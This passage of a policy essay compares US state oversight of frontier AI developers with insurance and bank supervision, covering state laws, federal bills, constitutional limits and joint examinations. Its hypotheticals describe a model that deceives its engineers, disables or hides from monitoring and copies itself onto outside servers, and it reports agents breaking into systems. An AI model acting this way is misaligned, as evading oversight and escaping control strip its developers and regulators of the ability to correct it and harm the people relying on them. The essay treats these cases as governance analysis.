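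Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the entire article with one based largely on California's law. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline but dropped the larger fines.

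Similarly, in insurance, several states relaxed strict limits on dividends after the NAIC agreed to accept weaker ones. But copying does not always weaken the rules. Illinois started with the same text and added audits.

The states also agreed on fairly easy requirements. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The new laws made these practices compulsory and more consistent, which probably cost the companies much less than a ban on risky models would have. Insurance regulators likewise agreed on shared forms long before they were willing to rely on one another's judgement.

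Federal pressure may have helped too, since Hochul acted soon after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Matching statutes make it harder to argue that developers face fifty incompatible sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging, while Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". The definitions support the common-model view, but "patchwork" seems right for audits and deadlines, and DIGIT's rules could add more differences.

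The shared definitions may not last, because nobody is responsible for updating them together. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and DIGIT will make its own recommendations from 2028. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered in California but would still be covered in New York. By contrast, when the NAIC amends its accounting manual, the change can take effect in many states without another vote.

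### What the states have not built

Suppose one of Larkfield's models deceives its engineers and disables a monitoring system. Larkfield would report the incident to agencies in three states. None of the agencies would be in charge, and California would have no special responsibility as the home state. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so DIGIT could pursue the matter regardless of how California responded.

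New York also could not accept Larkfield's report to California as sufficient. Both states can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but neither law has a similar provision for another state's rules. Separate reporting is a minor burden with three states, but Larkfield would have much more duplicate work if thirty states passed such laws and each required its own audit.

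The states have no joint examinations either. California and New York have not authorized their agencies to conduct examinations under these laws, so the states have little examination work to combine. Illinois's audits come closest, and other states could read any results that become public. But an auditor hired by the developer is a weaker check than public examiners who choose which records to inspect.

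Reviewers also lack a common handbook, whereas insurance examiners in Iowa and Nebraska follow the same seven phases. If reviewers in California and New York both read Larkfield's framework, one might accept its test for biological weapons while the other considered it useless, and neither could cite an agreed standard.

Sharing information is possible but undeveloped. DIGIT may send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and New York exempts these documents from its public records law. Illinois would still have to release its copy if Illinois law required it. California's law permits disclosure to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which might mean only California's. Narayan suggests sending the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

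Finally, no outside body reviews the AI regulators' work. The NAIC's accreditation reviews have missed serious failures, but they force an insurance department to open its files to outside reviewers. DIGIT will answer to the superintendent, the governor and the legislature. Its yearly reports must combine and anonymise incident information, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it overlooked a warning or responded too slowly.

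### Bills in Congress

Congress could override much of this state oversight. California's law says it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which protects state insurance law, would not protect state laws on AI developers in the same way. A White House official told Newsday that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation and that the strictest states should not set national policy.

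In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the bill would override some state laws. Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

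The draft would give the federal government a way to block a model, which DIGIT lacks because the RAISE Act has no such procedure. But the standard would be hard to meet. Officials might have good reason to worry about a model long before they could prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. If the bill also displaced state disclosure rules, they could lose some of the reports they would need as evidence.

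Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more specific requirement in a July 2026 bill: developers would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down the AI systems it covers. This would regulate how a company runs its systems, which the state laws mostly leave to the company's own framework.

A federal law could work alongside state oversight. If Congress created a strong national system for reporting incidents and left state law in place, California and New York could recognise it under their existing statutes. Larkfield would then follow one set of reporting rules. The RAISE Act would still require it to send New York copies of its incident reports, but California's law has no such requirement.

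## Could the insurance system be copied for frontier AI?

States could copy some parts of insurance supervision now, such as using common forms and sharing confidential reports. Other parts, including joint examinations, would need new state laws. Only Congress could give one regulator the power to stop a dangerous model nationwide.

Insurance supervision depends on six conditions: a licence that the state can withhold, an agreed way to measure risk, many companies spread over many home states, harm that develops slowly and can be compensated, legal protection for state law, and pooled money and staff. Frontier AI does not yet fully meet any of them. These conditions and most of the comparisons between insurers and AI developers are inferences from the insurance record. The arguments about the Constitution, federal bills and outside testing mostly come from lawyers and researchers who write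 about AI.

### The case for copying it

Larkfield AI, the hypothetical San Francisco developer, has customers in every state, as Prairie Casualty does. If more states passed frontier AI laws without coordinating, Larkfield would have to file more duplicate reports and answer more duplicate questions. Insurance regulators limit such duplication with common forms and shared examinations.

The states with frontier AI laws already agree on much of the text. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with European privacy law.

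More states may join them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills, including pending ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, with European and voluntary rules. All of them would have developers write and publish a safety framework and assess and reduce their models' risks. But the bills that would have required much more than companies were already doing had failed.

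State officials do not think they can regulate AI alone. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 23 states, including California, New York and Illinois, signed a letter asking Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They also wrote that states were trying to hold developers accountable under existing law, so their request is compatible with better state cooperation.

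### Can a state withhold a licence?

New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a licence, but the state's AI office, DIGIT, has no express power to reject a developer for having unsafe models.

StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposal to give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models. The proposal would also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that developers use.

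Even a real AI licence would protect New Yorkers less than an insurance licence does. New York can stop Prairie from selling its residents policies that the company may be unable to honour, but barring Larkfield would not stop a criminal in Ohio from using Larkfield's model to attack a hospital in Buffalo.

The best reply is that a licence would give the state bargaining power. Suppose Larkfield earns 8 per cent of its $2 billion in revenue from New York. Losing that market would cost it $160 million a year, more than 50 times the largest fine under the RAISE Act. Insurance licences work partly this way, because few national insurers can afford to lose a large state. This seems a good reason to create a licence, but a licence would not stop Larkfield from using a dangerous model in its own offices in California.

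The federal government is better placed to stop a model. On 12 June 2026 it blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Third Way complains in *Check Before Launch* that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing what had made the model safe. It wants a mandatory federal review before developers release frontier models. A bipartisan bill would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

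### Is there an agreed measure of danger?

Insurers of the same type calculate their required capital by the same rules, but the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lets each large AI developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose Larkfield tests whether its model helps untrained people plan a biological attack, and treats the model as dangerous if half of them succeed. A competitor sets its threshold at 30 per cent. If 40 per cent succeed with each company's model, the competitor must follow its own rules for dangerous models, but Larkfield does not have to. The two companies might also use different tests.

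Defenders of state oversight can point out that commissioners supervised insurers for more than a century before they adopted risk-based capital in the 1990s. Regulators can also act on events instead of test scores. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, explains that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no injury or damage:

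- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this;
- the developer loses control of a model.

States could attach a fixed response to each event. For example, a developer that lost control of a model might have 45 days to submit a plan for fixing its safeguards, the same time an insurer gets to submit a plan when its capital falls below the first threshold. A second loss of control within a year might require an examination. Fixed responses would make it harder for a regulator to put off an unpleasant decision.

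But an event trigger gives less warning than a capital ratio. Prairie's capital might fall for several years before the company fails, while Larkfield's first serious loss of control could be a disaster. Regulators would also rely on Larkfield to notice that a model had deceived it. Event triggers would be an improvement, but they would not solve the problem of measuring danger in advance.

The best source of common tests may be the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. If CAISI gave all five companies' models the same tests and shared the results, states could base their thresholds on them. The agreements are voluntary, so a state could not count on getting results for every model.

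### Who would be the home state?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California. If other states deferred to the state where a developer is based, California would become something close to a national regulator.

That would weaken the bargain behind insurance supervision. Iowa and Nebraska each rely on the other to supervise the insurers based there, so each has a reason to do the job well and can complain if the other does not. New York would get little in return for deferring to California. It would also be trusting a state that gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies it supervises, the same conflict of interest that critics see in Delaware's handling of Mark Walter's insurers.

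Copying the insurance definition of a home state would also cause trouble. The AI company xAI is organised under Nevada law, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, so Nevada would become its main supervisor, regardless of where its engineers work.

States rely on one another's examinations partly because there are thousands of insurers, but one skilled team could examine five frontier AI developers every year. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are so few labs, assessments run by the federal government could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

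This reply is persuasive, but it supports a joint team more than deference to a home state. The states could choose the state with the best staff to lead each examination. Insurance regulators already consider experience when they choose the lead state for a group.

### Is the harm slow enough?

Insurance examinations are slow. Iowa allows up to 110 days between the end of fieldwork and the commissioner's decision on the report. That delay is usually tolerable because most claims come due over months or years.

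AI incidents can happen much faster. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent also got into the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. An examiner who arrived months after such an attack could only help prevent another one.

Compensation might also fail, and no payment can make up for deaths. Suppose a cyberattack using Larkfield's model causes $10 billion in damage and Larkfield can pay only $2 billion. If a guaranty fund split the rest equally among the four other developers, each would owe $2 billion, as much as Larkfield earns in a year. Insurance guaranty funds can spread a failed insurer's debts over many more companies.

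A guaranty fund depends on harm developing slowly, but early reports and inspections could be even more valuable when an accident would be sudden. Some AI harm, such as fraud or a stolen database, is much easier to compensate than a mass killing. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms essential to making developers' other duties matter, but notes that the federal blueprint it reviewed states such liability only as a general principle. States could reasonably copy insurance examinations, with much shorter deadlines, without copying guaranty funds.

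### Would the courts and Congress allow it?

State laws on AI developers have no equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act to protect them from Congress or from the dormant Commerce Clause, the courts' rule against state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce.

#### National Pork Producers v. Ross

The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and of pork from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued but conceded that the law treated California's farmers the same as those in other states.

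The Court rejected the farm groups' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. Its earlier cases had mostly concerned states that protected local companies from outsiders. For example, New York had once barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk below the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers. Almost every state law has some effect outside the state, so the farm groups' rule would have threatened many ordinary laws.

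The groups also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case about cantaloupes. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The groups lost this argument too, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on why:

| Justices | Why the *Pike* claim failed |
|---|---|
| Gorsuch and Thomas | Judges cannot weigh moral benefits against financial costs, and the groups had not shown a substantial burden |
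| Barrett | The groups had plausibly described a substantial burden, but judges could not compare it with the law's benefits |
| Sotomayor and Kagan | Judges can make such comparisons, but the groups had not shown a substantial burden |

The other four justices would have let the *Pike* claim continue. *Ross* therefore makes it hard to challenge a state law merely for its effects elsewhere, but a company that can prove a very large burden might still succeed.

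#### What this means for AI laws

R Street's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI differs from pork because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for other markets. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, also argues that the dormant Commerce Clause still seriously limits state AI laws, though it accepts that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine.

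The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* takes the other side. In the late 1990s a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Companies can now locate users, check their identities and switch features off in particular states. The essay notes that the Supreme Court recognised how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-check law in 2025, although that case was about free speech.

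The Harvard essay seems right about today's frontier AI laws. Larkfield can publish one framework for every state, and sending an incident report to three agencies costs little more than sending it to one. R Street's argument would be stronger if a state told developers how to train their models. Larkfield can turn off a feature for users in New York, but training a separate model for them would be expensive. If a New York rule forced Larkfield to repeat a $300 million training run, the company would have much better evidence of a burden than the farm groups had.

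Insurance commissioners can order an insurer to correct its internal controls, and McCarran-Ferguson protects them when they do. State AI regulators would have less legal protection if they gave similar orders about training, although *Ross* does not clearly forbid such orders. They would be safer demanding information or setting conditions for using a model in their state.

Companies are still contesting states' power to regulate beyond their borders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a February 2026 brief, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, that *Ross* actually reaffirmed limits on that power. In its lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, xAI claimed that the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado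 had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), so the case is unlikely to settle how the Commerce Clause applies to frontier developers.

Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act face a separate risk. Lawfare warns that courts may ask whether making companies publish information about their models violates the First Amendment. Even a McCarran-Ferguson Act for AI would not remove this risk, because Congress cannot waive the right to free speech.

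#### Preemption by Congress

ICLE's *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) argues that *Ross* and similar decisions have moved these disputes from the courts to Congress and the president. The president cannot do much alone because, according to the Harvard essay, federal agencies need authority from Congress to displace state law or attach new conditions to grants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Department of Justice had met the March deadline in President Trump's order against state AI laws, by creating its litigation task force.

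Congress is the larger threat, but it could also be the states' best protection. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft "Great American AI Act" that borrows heavily from the state laws. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let federal officials block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

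To make coexistence with federal rules easier, all three state frontier AI laws let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it is unclear whether these provisions would reduce the risk of a legal challenge.

Congress could instead set national minimum standards and expressly let states enforce them or add to them. But AI regulators have much less to show Congress than insurance regulators had in 1945. The states already had well-established insurance departments when Congress protected them that year, whereas New York's AI office has only just begun to hire.

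### Who would pay for the examiners?

A joint system for frontier AI would depend on perhaps five companies for its funding, but the sums could be manageable. Suppose the states shared 60 specialists, each at a full cost of $500,000 a year. The total would be $30 million a year, or $6 million per developer, which is 0.3 per cent of Larkfield's revenue.

Finding the specialists and keeping them independent may be harder. Frontier developers compete for the same people and can pay them much more. Setting the levy by a fixed formula in the statute would help protect the regulator's independence, because the regulator would not have to negotiate its budget with the companies.

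The states could also delay a safety check by employing too few people. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that mandatory federal testing would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The same would be true of a state office. Pooling specialists makes more sense than having New York, California and Illinois each hire someone to test the same model for the same danger.

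### The bank supervisors' system

State bank supervisors have built a system that may suit frontier AI better than the NAIC's. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) coordinates the supervision of payments companies that need licences from many states. In an early trial, five states examined one money transmitter and twelve accepted the report. CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* describes the programme that followed in 2020. The programme applied to 78 of the largest payments and cryptocurrency companies, which each operated in at least 40 states and together moved more than $1 trillion a year.

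One state leads each examination, with examiners from across the country, including experts in cyber security and money laundering. Other states can join the examination, use its results for their own work or accept them. CSBS's *All Networked Supervision Workstreams* says that every state regulating these businesses will take part in or accept a single examination of each of 75 firms. States completed or scheduled 58 such examinations in one year, according to CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination*, and have started a similar programme for large mortgage companies.

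The examiners use the State Examination System, which CSBS added in 2020 to NMLS, the states' shared licensing platform. The system lets them run a joint examination from start to finish and share their findings.

This design suits frontier AI because it can work even if companies are concentrated in a few home states. New York could lead an examination of a California developer with help from Illinois, so California would not have to supervise the whole industry. The design would also put scarce experts where they are most useful.

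The programme's success does not show that AI regulators could do the same immediately. The bank supervisors already had licensing powers and examiners, so they mainly had to agree on how to use them together. They also wanted to avoid federal intervention, and plans for NMLS ahead of 2020 included a state system strong enough to produce "fewer calls for federal preemption".

#### Narayan's proposal

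In September 2026 Narayan proposed that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports securely with other states. The State Examination System is one plausible choice. New York could start without new legislation, as Narayan notes, because the RAISE Act already lets DIGIT send reports to other government bodies.

Narayan's main reason is that serious risks may appear before the public can use a model. Developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. From January, New York should receive regular summaries of these models' risks. Virginia, where many data centres operate, has no similar law, though its officials might have good reason to read the summaries.

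The proposal would cost little and is probably the best first step available. At first, though, sharing would mostly go one way, because California's law may not allow its emergency office to send reports in return. New York would also need a confidentiality agreement like the NAIC's, limited to states whose public records laws let them keep the reports secret.

More recipients also mean more chances of a leak, and a report might explain how a model got past its safeguards or helped someone design a weapon. New York would do better to send detailed reports only to trained officials in states that had signed such an agreement, and shorter warnings to everyone else.

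### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

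OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

These evaluators could learn far more than DIGIT would from a written framework. An evaluator at Larkfield might discover that engineers had skipped a promised test. The evaluator could publish a criticism, with some redactions, but could not order the company to run the test, and Larkfield might decide not to renew the agreement. Resident bank examiners, by contrast, are public officials with legal powers, and their agency can order a bank to change.

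When Iowa examines an insurer, it can hire outside actuaries and charge the insurer for them, but the actuaries work for Iowa. A state could similarly hire METR or one of its competitors to examine Larkfield. Working for the state would give the evaluator more independence, and the state would choose the questions and receive the full results. The state would need a statute to make Larkfield cooperate.

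Someone would also have to check that the evaluators stayed independent, especially if they hoped for more work from the developers. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report on this every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An outside check seems sensible because, in accreditation, commissioners judged one another and rarely failed anyone.

### Which parts could start now?

States could begin several parts of a joint system without waiting for the rest:

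| Part | What states can do under present law | What they would need for the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting forms | Agree on the same questions and format | Amended statutes to match the deadlines |
| Shared audit handbook | Write one and recommend it to auditors | A statute or valid rule that makes auditors follow it |
| Joint examinations | Examine a developer that agrees to take part | Statutes giving each state's office power to examine |
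| Home-state deference | Read another state's findings before acting | Statutes that let one state's examination or report satisfy another's requirements |
| Accreditation of state offices | Invite outsiders to review their work | Deference statutes, so that a poor review has consequences |
| Joint agency with binding standards | Plan one | An interstate compact, preferably approved by Congress |
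| Power to stop a model nationwide | Ask the developer to stop | An Act of Congress |

**Common forms should come first**, because they require less trust between states than joint examinations do. DIGIT can already decide what its disclosure statement looks like and make rules on reporting. If California and Illinois accepted the same incident form, Larkfield could send it to all three states within New York's 72-hour deadline, which would also meet California's longer one.

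**A shared handbook would be most useful before Illinois's audits begin in 2028.** It could explain how to sample records, check that a test took place and decide whether an auditor has a conflict of interest. It would be less useful in other states, where audit requirements have been hard to pass. CSIS found that legislators dropped outside evaluation from the RAISE Act, and that they added it to SB 53 but later removed it. States that made a handbook binding should publish it for free and decide who could amend it, to avoid the NAIC's problems with copyright and delegated power.

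**The next round of legislation should authorize joint examinations.** The National Law Review predicted that developers would face examinations as intensive as those New York's financial regulator conducts for cyber security, with detailed document requests. The final RAISE Act does not expressly give DIGIT the power to conduct such examinations. A model statute could let each state's office inspect records, interview employees under oath and share the results with other states. It could also let states accept a joint report, as they do for payments companies.

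**States can adopt full deference and accreditation later.** With three state offices, the other two would judge each one, and all three might be reluctant to judge harshly. Losing accreditation would also have no effect until states had a reason to rely on one another's examinations. A compact would take even longer, and *Amica* shows the danger of letting a compact's standards override state statutes without Congress's approval.

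### One incident under two systems

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 May 2028, Larkfield's engineers discover that an unreleased model has deceived them. It hid its activity from their monitoring software and used a stolen password to run copies of itself on another company's servers in Virginia. The engineers shut down the copies that afternoon. Nobody is hurt, and Larkfield keeps using the original model for its own research.

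Under present law, Larkfield must decide whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If it concludes that it did not, it might not have to report the incident at all. States could still learn about it from a whistleblower or from Larkfield's next risk summary. The table assumes that Larkfield decides to report, and compares this with a joint system that has event triggers, examination powers and a shared platform:

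| Date | Present law | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Larkfield assesses whether the incident is serious enough to report | Larkfield must report the loss of control even though nobody was hurt |
| 4 May, 9 a.m. | Reports are due in New York and Illinois | One report is due, and every participating state can read it |
| 8 May | New York can share its copy but cannot inspect Larkfield's systems | A team led by New York arrives and examines the logs |
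| 16 May | The report is due in California | The team sends the states its first findings |
| June | Each state relies mainly on what Larkfield has told it | States accept the team's findings or explain why they disagree |

In the joint system, the examiners might find that the model had tried the same thing twice before and that managers had ignored a warning. Virginia could ask the server company whether any copies remained. Larkfield would deal with one team instead of three, and the states could base their decisions on one set of facts.

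They might still disagree about the remedy. Regulators could restrict the model in New York if the state legislature had created a real licence. California would be best placed to stop Larkfield from using it in San Francisco, but might hesitate to act against a large local employer. Unless Congress had empowered a federal agency to intervene, other states could do little except threaten to limit Larkfield's access to their markets.

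The joint system would also do nothing to stop the copies on 1 May. If they had begun an attack that morning, the result would have depended on how quickly Larkfield and the server company could shut them down, since the examination team would have arrived a week later. States would therefore need to check in advance that developers could detect and stop such a model, and could ask them to prove it in regular drills.
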